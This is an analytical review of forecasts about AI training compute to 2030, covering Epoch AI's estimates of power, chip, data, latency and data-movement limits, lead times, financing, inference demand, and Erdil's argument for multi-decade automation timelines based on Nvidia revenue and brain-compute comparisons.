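Epoch AI's median estimate was that by 2030 one company could put the equivalent of 100 million H100s into a single training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. This estimate allowed for chips going to rival companies and for chips that would be busy serving customers. The median would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

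On these estimates, a company would run out of electricity before it ran out of chips. The median chip supply, equivalent to 100 million H100s, would draw about 43 GW, assuming 1,700 watts per H100 and the expected fourfold gain in efficiency. The central estimate of the power available for one company's run was 8 GW, enough for only about a fifth of the chips it could obtain.

### Delays that more chips cannot remove

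Some of the work in training has to happen in sequence. A model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. The next batch also has to wait until the model has learned from the last one. A run therefore takes at least

delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

however many chips the company buys. This limit is the "latency wall".

Epoch AI estimated that an H100-era system needs at least 120 microseconds per layer to process each batch, counting the forward and backward passes. It assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured size for GPT-4, and a nine-month run. The largest model that could be trained in that time has 700 trillion parameters and, by Epoch's rule for depth, about 900 layers, so each batch takes at least 0.11 seconds. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model needs 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million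 batches, which take roughly nine months to process. The run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Communication is slower between servers than within one, and allowing for this lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is still 35 times the run that Epoch thought feasible.

Here are the four limits together, with the data estimate from the same report.

| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Run it allows (80% interval) |
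|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP |

A training run needs all four things at once, so the lowest of the four limits sets its maximum size. Spare chips are useless without the electricity to run them. The authors thought electricity might be easier to expand than chip production, because many firms can build power stations but very few can package AI chips. If companies solved the power problem, chip supply would soon limit them instead.

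Epoch called a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP likely, and in one place very likely, which is fairly strong wording for these numbers. That figure is the geometric midpoint of the power range in the table, so the odds of a run that size are about even before counting the other limits. The wording is reasonable only if Epoch's supply estimates were as conservative as it said.

### The cost of moving data between chips

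Chips start to waste time waiting for data long before latency stops a training run. Epoch AI left this out of its scaling report, although it said in a note that the waste would probably matter sooner than latency. Three months later, *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimated where the waste begins. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch, and Schneider-Joseph used a mathematical model because an experiment would have taken millions of chips.

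An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so to stay busy it has to use each number many times. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, which allow a lot of reuse. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications but moves only about 3n² numbers, or n/3 multiplications for every number moved. With 8-bit numbers, the multiplications take as long as the data transfer when n is about 900, and if the matrices are much smaller, the processor has to wait for data.

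Adding chips to a run means cutting the matrices into smaller pieces. When each dimension of the matrices halves, the work in each piece falls to an eighth but the data falls only to a quarter, so each multiplication needs twice as much data. The same is true of data sent between chips, which travels over even slower connections.

Engineers can also give different layers to different chips, but then the chips for the later layers sit idle until the first results arrive. If they divide the layers into ten groups and the batch into ten pieces, a simple schedule leaves each group idle for 9 steps out of 19. A cleverer schedule reduces the idle time, and so does using more pieces, but smaller pieces again mean smaller matrices. Larger batches would help with all of this, but beyond a "critical batch size" extra text hardly improves each update.

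Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had a program search for the best way to divide the work, assuming a run of three months. On H100s, efficiency fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once the run exceeded about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold for the older A100 was slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia had since improved the speed of arithmetic more than the speed of the connections. Past this point a company can still train larger models, but it gets less for its money. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that ten times as many chips would do about five times as much work. They put the absolute limit, where more chips add nothing, at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

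The threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ is ten times lower than the run that the scaling report called feasible. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because in the paper's formula both limits vary as

(batch size × run length ÷ number of layers)²

so modest changes have large effects. The paper assumes 4 million tokens per batch. Doubling both the batch and the length of the run raises the threshold sixteenfold, to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The authors warned that the formula could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred, and they had ignored broken chips, which made their results optimistic.

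The two latency limits are close even though their assumptions differ widely. The scaling report assumes batches 15 times as large as the paper's and training runs three times as long, which should allow a much bigger model. But it also assumes about nine times as many layers and more than three times the delay per layer, which nearly cancels out that gain.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggested several ways to raise the threshold. Cutting every delay to a tenth would raise it only to 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and connecting all the chips as fast as those within one server would raise it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10³¹, though the authors thought this might be unrealistic. Changing the models could raise it further. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported that useful batch sizes grow quickly with training compute, and if this held for the largest models, the threshold would rise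 to 3 × 10³³. The authors considered that rather optimistic. Wider models with fewer layers would also help, but they found little good research on how much performance such models lose.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the paper for the website, mentions both limits and adds that "we may hit these in ~3 years". The paper gives three years only for the loss of efficiency and about seven for the latency wall. Even these estimates are a little early, since growth of 4.2 times a year from the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the largest known runs of mid-2024 would take about four years to reach the first limit and nine to reach the second. Money might run out sooner, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

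### Slow or fast, compared with what?

The 2024 scaling report appears among Epoch's findings that tempered claims of rapid AI progress because it lists obstacles, but most of its readers took it as good news for scaling. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, includes the answer "yes" in its title. The Decoder, an AI news site, opened with a fair summary, reporting that training runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could be feasible and that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles.

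The report supports fast progress over the view that scaling was about to hit a wall, since it finds that compute could keep growing at the historical rate for six more years. It tempers only the belief that compute could grow much faster than that, or without limit. It gives no reason to revise a forecast that extends the historical trend to 2030. The top of the power range is ten times the trend value for 2030, so even a very lucky company could get only about 20 months ahead of the trend.

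The authors also did not predict that anyone would pay for such a run, which would need chips costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch later gave reasons to expect slower growth in spending, including in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Those arguments provide more evidence that Epoch was willing to discourage excitement about AI than the physical limits do.

### The 2025 update

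Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and which was published in September 2025, treated continued growth as the most likely outcome, whereas the earlier report had only called it feasible. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest of 2025. This is half the earlier figure, but only six months' difference if compute grows fourfold a year.

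Epoch's later estimate of the power needed for the largest training runs was higher, even though it was for half as much computation. Power use for these runs already exceeded 100 MW and had been growing 2.1-fold a year, a trend that would bring it to about 10 GW by 2030. Epoch took this figure from the trend and did not repeat its earlier calculation. One of the three factors in that calculation was longer training runs, but recent reports suggested that leading runs had settled at around two months. A company that trains for too long risks being overtaken by a rival that starts later with better methods and chips. Without longer runs, a given amount of computation needs three times as much power, which is about the difference between the two estimates.

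Epoch AI acknowledged that training runs beyond a few gigawatts might prove impossible to organise by 2030. It still expected companies to manage several gigawatts by dividing runs between sites and by building solar farms with batteries or gas plants that bypass the grid. The world has enough electricity, but it is hard to get 10 GW to a single company's training run. In one of Epoch's projections, all AI would use about 1.2% of the world's electricity by 2030, and in another 2.4%.

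The chip supply also looks tighter on the 2025 numbers than Epoch AI suggested. Epoch expected the world's installed AI computing power to grow 2.3-fold a year, or about 64-fold in five years, while the computation used in the largest training run grew a thousandfold. It noted that a leading run occupied only about 2.5% of installed capacity, so runs could grow faster than the total. But if runs stay the same length, that share must rise about sixteenfold, to roughly 40%. In 2024 Epoch had estimated that the leading company could devote about 26% of the world's AI chips to one run, with 40% at the top of the range. The projection for 2030 therefore leaves almost no spare chips, and growth at that rate could not continue for long afterwards unless chip production sped up or runs became longer.

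Construction had kept up with the trend so far. By the time of the update, the largest clusters of Nvidia chips had more than 100,000 H100s, at least six times as many as Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, and companies were building larger ones. Epoch AI judged spending plans consistent with the trend until about 2028. It counted GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 among the first models of a larger class than GPT-4, and their benchmark scores had improved about as much as the extra compute would suggest.

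### What the trend implies for 2026

If the trend in the 2024 report has held, the largest training run of 2026 should use about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The power trend in the 2025 update implies a site or group of sites with more than 200 MW. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since 200 MW can power about 118,000 H100s, which would do about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two months of 8-bit training.

It is harder to establish whether any 2026 model has used that much, because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre, but this only gives an upper limit on the compute a company used for training there. Epoch AI found that large AI developers had been using 60 to 80% of their compute to run finished models, and they also need chips for experiments. The meaning of "training compute" has also become less clear, because more of the total now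 goes into the later stages of training, in which models generate practice material for themselves, and estimates vary with how much of this they include. A fivefold error, which Sevilla allowed for in the Gemini Ultra estimate, equals about 14 months of growth, so a slowdown that began this year could stay hidden until well into 2027.

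## Slowdown from lead times, financing and training length

Even if enough electricity and chips exist to keep scaling until 2030, companies have to pay for them years before they know what the resulting models will earn. In 2025 and 2026, Epoch AI published several arguments, mostly signed essays in Gradient Updates, about whether money, construction times or a shortage of chips would slow the growth in compute.

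### Longer projects, slower investment

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which Epoch AI published in September 2025, begins with investors' caution. Giving a company a thousand times more compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Investors will therefore probably pay for a smaller increase, wait until customers are using the resulting products, and then decide on the next increase. Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion in early 2024 met with disbelief. The essay also expresses doubt about Epoch's own economic model, GATE, in which it would be optimal to invest $25 trillion at once.

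The wait between planning a project and deploying the model, called the lead time, gets longer as the sums get larger.

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
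| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A $300 billion chip factory has a lead time four years longer than a typical chip purchase of about $170 million. The investment is a little over three orders of magnitude larger, so each tenfold increase adds about 1.2 years, which Epoch AI rounded to "around a year". Near the end, however, the essay gives eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible. It does not explain the change, and its table supports the figure of about a year.

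The essay puts OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. Reaching a trillion dollars takes 67-fold growth:

ln(67) ÷ ln(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years

Counting from mid-2025, that gives late 2030, in line with Epoch's "around 2030". Epoch's estimate that longer lead times would delay the trillion-dollar cluster to around 2035 is harder to reproduce. Growing 67-fold means 1.8 tenfold increases. If each adds one year to the lead time and the final project finishes that much later, the cluster would be completed in 2032.

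Epoch wrote that the delays accumulate, without giving a formula. One version that does reach 2035 has the company growing in rounds of 2.2-fold. A round takes one year at the start, and each later round is longer by all the lead time added so far. On average over the whole period, the company is 0.9 of a tenfold increase above its starting point, so the average round takes 1.9 years:

5.3 rounds × 1.9 years ≈ 10 years

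| Lead time added per tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar cluster, delay counted once | Delay added to every round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2030 |
| 4 months | 2031 | 2032 |
| 8 months | 2032 | 2034 |
| 1 year | 2032 | 2035 |

The 2035 date therefore depends on both the longer lead time and a company waiting out the whole delay before every round. The second condition is a strong assumption, because companies can plan the next data centre while still building the last one.

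The starting figure also looks too low. Epoch calculated the growth rate from OpenAI's spending on compute, about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. These are yearly bills, mostly for rented chips, not the value of the chips. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Building one gigawatt costs about $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so OpenAI was already using equipment and buildings worth roughly $70 billion. If that value grows 2.2-fold a year, it reaches a trillion dollars in 2029, and adding the delay to every round moves this only to 2031.

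The authors were confident about the direction of the effect but not its size. They noted that xAI had built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal, and that a government programme could speed up construction further. Their claim also covered only a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if companies gave training a larger share. One of the authors, Yafah Edelman, did preliminary research on the subject with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of effective altruism, a movement that critics accuse of spreading alarm about AI.

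### The longest useful training run

A company can also get more compute out of the chips it already has by training for longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5, based on 38 models.

Beyond a certain length, a run makes the model worse than it could have been, because the company has to start earlier, with older methods and chips, to release it on the same date. Epoch estimated that better methods were worth a factor of 3 a year and cheaper hardware a factor of 1.35, or 4.05 together. In a simple version of the calculation, a run of T years that ends on a fixed date has an effective compute proportional to

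T ÷ 4.05ᵀ

This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's median estimate, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend continued, training runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If total training compute grows fourfold a year and longer runs contribute 1.4-fold of that, growth would fall to 2.9-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.4) once runs stopped getting longer, a loss of about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. Epoch attributed about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, and losing that third would reduce growth to 2.5-fold a year. Over three years, the largest run would then grow 16-fold to 23-fold instead of 64-fold. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but this would need more power.

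Training runs may have stopped getting longer earlier than Epoch expected. Epoch's trend implies runs of about five months in late 2025, but *AI in 2030* cited reports that leading runs had settled at around two months. By the formula above, a two-month run gets half the effective compute of a run of the best possible length, and a six-month run gets 94%. A company under pressure from rivals could reasonably accept that loss to release a model sooner. If runs have stopped lengthening, the loss of growth that Epoch expected around 2027 has already begun.

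### Reasoning training and GPT-5

Reasoning models go through reinforcement learning as a second stage of training. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argued that this stage could not keep growing at its early pace. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on its o3 model as on o1, released four months earlier. Three such increases a year would multiply that compute by a thousand, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Once reasoning training takes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does.

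When this would happen depended on how much compute the companies were already using, which they mostly kept secret. The best clue was DeepSeek's R1, a model with benchmark scores close to o1's. Epoch AI estimated that its reasoning stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. The largest complete training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 170 times as much. At the pace set by o1 and o3, that gap would take about nine months to close, and Epoch AI suggested that it might close within a year.

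The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the effect on AI's abilities is less certain. Progress could continue after compute growth slowed if most of it had come from better data and methods. It could also stall sooner if companies ran out of suitable problems, or if training on mathematics and code did little for other kinds of work. Epoch's essay left these possibilities open and said that o3 was very likely not near the ceiling.

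GPT-5's release in August 2025 seemed to confirm that scaling had stalled. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI having learned to get much more out of post-training, the later stages of training. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million for the first stage and $2 million for post-training. With the new methods, a company could match it by spending $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time, and it was under pressure from rivals. OpenAI's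 estimated spending on all research compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

According to the same essay, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over that period, but the largest models were not always the best. A chart of the largest runs therefore overstates how much compute went into the models people used.

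Epoch expected the pause to be temporary, because post-training could not grow at its early pace for much more than another year. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but the forecast is hard to check without a published compute figure.

### A shortage of chips for customers

Companies also need chips for inference, which means running their finished models. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

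The answer depends mainly on how much text the model has to read first. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic. Writing the reply is slow for a different reason, because the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every new token. Serving many users together spreads that cost, up to about 870 users for a rack of 72 chips when prompts are 8,000 tokens long. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the useful limit falls to 130 users. Emberson and Sevilla corrected their calculation using 111 real tests and arrived at these totals:

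| Length of prompt | Output the chips could produce |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

They estimated demand by applying the heavy AI use reported at Apple and Meta to the world's roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily. This gave between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Other indicators suggested that demand was growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for supply.

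At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold a year. Demand was already eight times what the chips could produce under the highest demand estimate and the longest prompts, but a shortage was more than four years away under the lowest estimate and short prompts. The chips in the estimate also made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI called the figures highly uncertain, and they are better evidence of the market's direction than of when a shortage would begin.

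Events since then have mostly supported the direction of the essay's projection. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to secure enough computing power and had agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use its chips. The supply of computing power has grown faster than the essay projected, at least for AI agents, which work with long prompts. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed 4.6-fold growth in this capacity over a year, still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

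Part of the shortage comes from the companies' own choices. According to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), a Swedish report that draws on the Financial Times, only about 25% of Anthropic's capacity serves paying customers, and the rest goes to research and training. Anthropic could serve many more customers by doing less research, so a shortage of inference capacity could slow AI progress even if the total number of chips kept growing.

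### Whether the money will run out

The lead-time essay had assumed that investors would be cautious. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), Campbell Hutcheson examined how Anthropic was paying for new data centres and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic had announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the plan: $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for data centres at five sites.

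Separate companies, not Anthropic, borrow this money, buy the equipment or put up the buildings, and repay the lenders from the rent. Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, guarantees most of the repayment on $30 billion of the chip debt. Google gives similar support for the data-centre rents. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. The unguaranteed part is also repaid last, so the guarantee explains only some of the difference in rates.

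The case shows that lenders would finance a company with little record of steady income when a larger supplier shared the risk. It is weaker evidence of what happens if suppliers run short of money or trust. By the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle were all investing more than their operations brought in, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but had raised $11 billion. Still, those four companies and Microsoft, the five largest builders, spent $230 billion in the quarter, 118% more than a year earlier.

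Anthropic's finances are similarly mixed. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports $895 billion of obligations and planned investments, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, but the investment firm Blackstone expected rating agencies to rate the company's debt just below investment grade. Hutcheson's conclusion has held for the few months since he published it. Within a year, Epoch published one essay in which investors' caution slows AI down and another in which money is not the immediate obstacle.

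### What the companies have spent since

The near-term part of the lead-time forecast has failed so far. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025. If the delay applies to every round of growth, as the 2035 date seems to require, spending should have roughly doubled in the first year, to about $32 billion. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026). In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

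Even the essay's starting rate of 2.2-fold was probably too low when it appeared. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) put OpenAI's 2025 bill at around three times its 2024 bill.

Higher prices account for some of the growth in spending, since the cost of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026. But construction has not slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Companies have also signed long contracts that they cannot cancel, so they sometimes commit to one investment before seeing what the last one earns.

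It is too early to test the longer forecast, because companies planned many of the data centres that opened in 2026 before the essay appeared. With lead times of two to three years, any slowdown in new projects would show up in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has told investors that it expects to have 30 GW by 2030, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would be over a trillion dollars of compute five years before the essay's delayed date, but the figure is a projection from a company seeking money.

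In a later Epoch AI essay on the compute of leading companies, Josh You gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share was growing. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a share of 20% doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the industry's investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which he thought feasible only if AI greatly sped up the whole economy. The limit may arrive sooner than his example suggests, because Epoch AI found in October 2026 that new computing capacity was growing only about 2.5-fold a year.

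## Arguments for long timelines and against runaway AI research

Limits on text, electricity and money affect how fast companies can make AI models larger, but they are not enough to predict when AI could take over people's jobs. Ege Erdil, who had worked on Epoch's estimate of the limits to moving data between chips, addressed that question in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), a signed essay for Gradient Updates. His median estimate put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away. He also argued that AI was unlikely to speed up AI research enough to bring that date suddenly closer.

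The forecast was conservative only by the standards of the AI field. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years. *AI 2027*, a scenario that had recently appeared, was similarly fast. By contrast, the economist William Nordhaus thought there might be more than a century left, and Erdil expected most people to find 20 years aggressive. Many of his colleagues at Epoch had shorter timelines than he did. Although his essay's title refers to several decades, he gave a 30% chance of full automation within ten years. Erdil later left Epoch for the start-up Mechanize.

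### From Nvidia's revenue to a date

Erdil objected that people who argue for short timelines rarely say which trend they are extending. They often point to how much AI has improved in five years and how little seems to be left. No benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work, and extrapolating the share of American income that goes to workers would put automation a century or more away. He thought revenue was the most reliable trend, and Nvidia's revenue the best to use, because the company publishes results every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI developers.

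He then needed a level of revenue that would correspond to full automation, and used the world's wage bill for remote work:

- Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. This comes to $7.4 trillion a year.
- The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion.
- Most other countries have a smaller share of such jobs, so he lowered the total to $20 trillion.

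Nvidia's revenue was $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Reaching $20 trillion would require a 153-fold increase, or about 7.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take about 7.3 years, which agrees with Erdil's result of 7 to 8 years.

Erdil did not believe revenue would keep doubling every year. Internet companies' revenue grew from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, roughly ten doublings in ten years, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. Nvidia's growth rate was already falling, because the company had been adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter since early 2023. At that pace, $80 billion a year, revenue would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil considered clearly too pessimistic. He preferred a path between annual doubling and linear growth, on which the growth rate falls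 by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% under linear growth.

He wrote that the exact figure of 30% mattered for the date, but not for the conclusion that timelines are several decades long, which he thought would follow from any slowdown. A simple calculation suggests that not every slowdown would be enough. It assumes that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes longer as the growth rate falls.

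| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years from $130 billion to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 25% | 21 |
| 30% | 29 |

A mild slowdown adds only a few years, and reaching two decades takes a slowdown of about 25% per doubling. Erdil's figure of 30% gives his median of 20 years if the first doubling takes about eight months instead of a year. Both the date and the conclusion therefore depend on the size of the slowdown, which Erdil based on a judgement about how booming industries usually behave.

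The $20 trillion threshold is also open to question. If AI did remote work at a tenth of the present wage, companies could automate all of it for $2 trillion a year, which was less than four doublings away in 2025. A commenter on Sharmake's repost of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Nvidia's revenue, like investment, measures the resources going into AI and is a poor guide to how much work AI has automated. Companies buy chips in the hope of future earnings, so Nvidia could do very well for years while its customers automated little.

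### Nvidia's results since the essay

Nvidia's revenue has not followed the straight line. The table shows its quarterly revenue and how much its annualised revenue (four times the quarterly figure) changed each quarter.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Added to annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $41 billion |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $44 billion |
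| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $54 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $58 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $78 billion |

The smallest of these increases is twice what Erdil's linear trend implies, and the latest, which Nvidia announced in November 2026, is nearly four times what it implies. Extended from January 2025, the trend puts annualised revenue at about $300 billion by October 2026, but the actual figure was $463 billion.

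The results count less against the path Erdil preferred. From the same starting point, doubling every year would have led to about $530 billion, while growth that fell by 30% with each doubling would have led to about $450 billion. The actual figure is much closer to the second. But growth should be slowing on that path, and it has sped up. Revenue rose by 65% in the financial year to January 2026, and in the latest quarter it was 103% higher than a year earlier.

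At 103% a year, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, at the early end of Erdil's original range of 7 to 8 years. The simple extrapolation has therefore held for a year and a half. This is little evidence about whether an internet-style slowdown will follow, since internet revenues had also doubled steadily for a decade by 1999.

### What customers pay for AI

The revenue of companies that sell AI models is a better guide to how useful the models are. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published in Epoch's newsletter, adds up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate equivalent to 7.5-fold a year in 2026.

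Erdil had said he would be surprised if the industry's revenue at least doubled every year for eight years. In the first of those years, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew far faster than that. The two companies' figures are not quite comparable, since Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may also have slowed during 2026. The combined total nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took about four months to double again.

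You and Bye left open whether the revenue boom would last. Coding agents became much more useful around the end of 2025, and revenue may have jumped for that reason alone. ChatGPT had a similar effect in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, but growth slowed to threefold the next year. Alternatively, each new level of ability may bring in new customers, in which case revenue could keep growing as long as the models improve. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought Anthropic's growth rate in early 2026, equivalent to 81-fold a year, was unlikely to last because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers.

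You and Bye calculated that if the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They meant this as an argument that either growth slows within six years or AI transforms the economy, not as a forecast. The same growth would pass Erdil's $20 trillion in 2031. But one estimate they cite puts current revenue for the whole generative AI market at about $175 billion a year, less than 1% of the wages Erdil wanted AI to replace.

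### Computing power of human brains

Erdil reached a similar date with a second argument. He expected that AI would at first need at least as much computing power to do remote work as the brains of the people who do it now. He based this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers easily beat people at tasks for which the brain did not evolve, such as arithmetic, but have difficulty with many ordinary human tasks. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at writing research reports like those from OpenAI's Deep Research agent. He expected this speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on more of the work people are good at. AI models also still needed more examples than people do to learn something.

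He compared all the world's brains with the chips that people might be running in 20 years:

brains: 8 billion people × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP a second

chips: $10 trillion a year × 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar ÷ 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP a second

The chips would have about ten times the computing power of the brains, which Erdil considered a reasonable point for AI's work to become more economically important than human work. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could do a total of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP a second, or 1/2,000 of the brains' total.

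If chips deliver 35% more computation per dollar each year, the rate Sevilla gave in 2024, they improve tenfold in about eight years. After about 12 years rather than 20, spending $10 trillion a year would then buy as much computation as the world's brains perform. A tenfold error in the estimate of a single brain's computation would move the date by another eight years in either direction.

The 20-year date also depends on spending growing much more slowly than it has. Epoch's 2026 estimates of annual growth in AI computing capacity range from 2.5-fold to 3.4-fold, depending on what is counted. At those rates a two-thousandfold increase takes six to eight years, so chips would match brains between 2031 and 2033, about when the simple revenue extrapolation reaches $20 trillion. Both of Erdil's approaches therefore give dates in the early 2030s if present growth continues and in the 2040s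 if it slows, so they are not really independent evidence for a slowdown.

### Revenue per chip

Erdil argued that if AI were already far more productive than people, each chip should be earning far more than a person produces. In early 2025 the world had a few million H100-equivalents, and the AI industry earned perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That is about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, roughly the world's output per person. He added that revenue per chip had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT's release, even though models had improved enormously, and that he would not be surprised if it fell by 2030.

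Two ways of checking this give different answers. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026. Over the same period, the world's computing capacity would have grown four- to seven-fold if it grew 2.5-fold to 3.4-fold a year. By this comparison, revenue per unit of computing power has at least doubled and may have nearly quadrupled. Higher prices and the two companies' growing share of the market could explain part of the rise.

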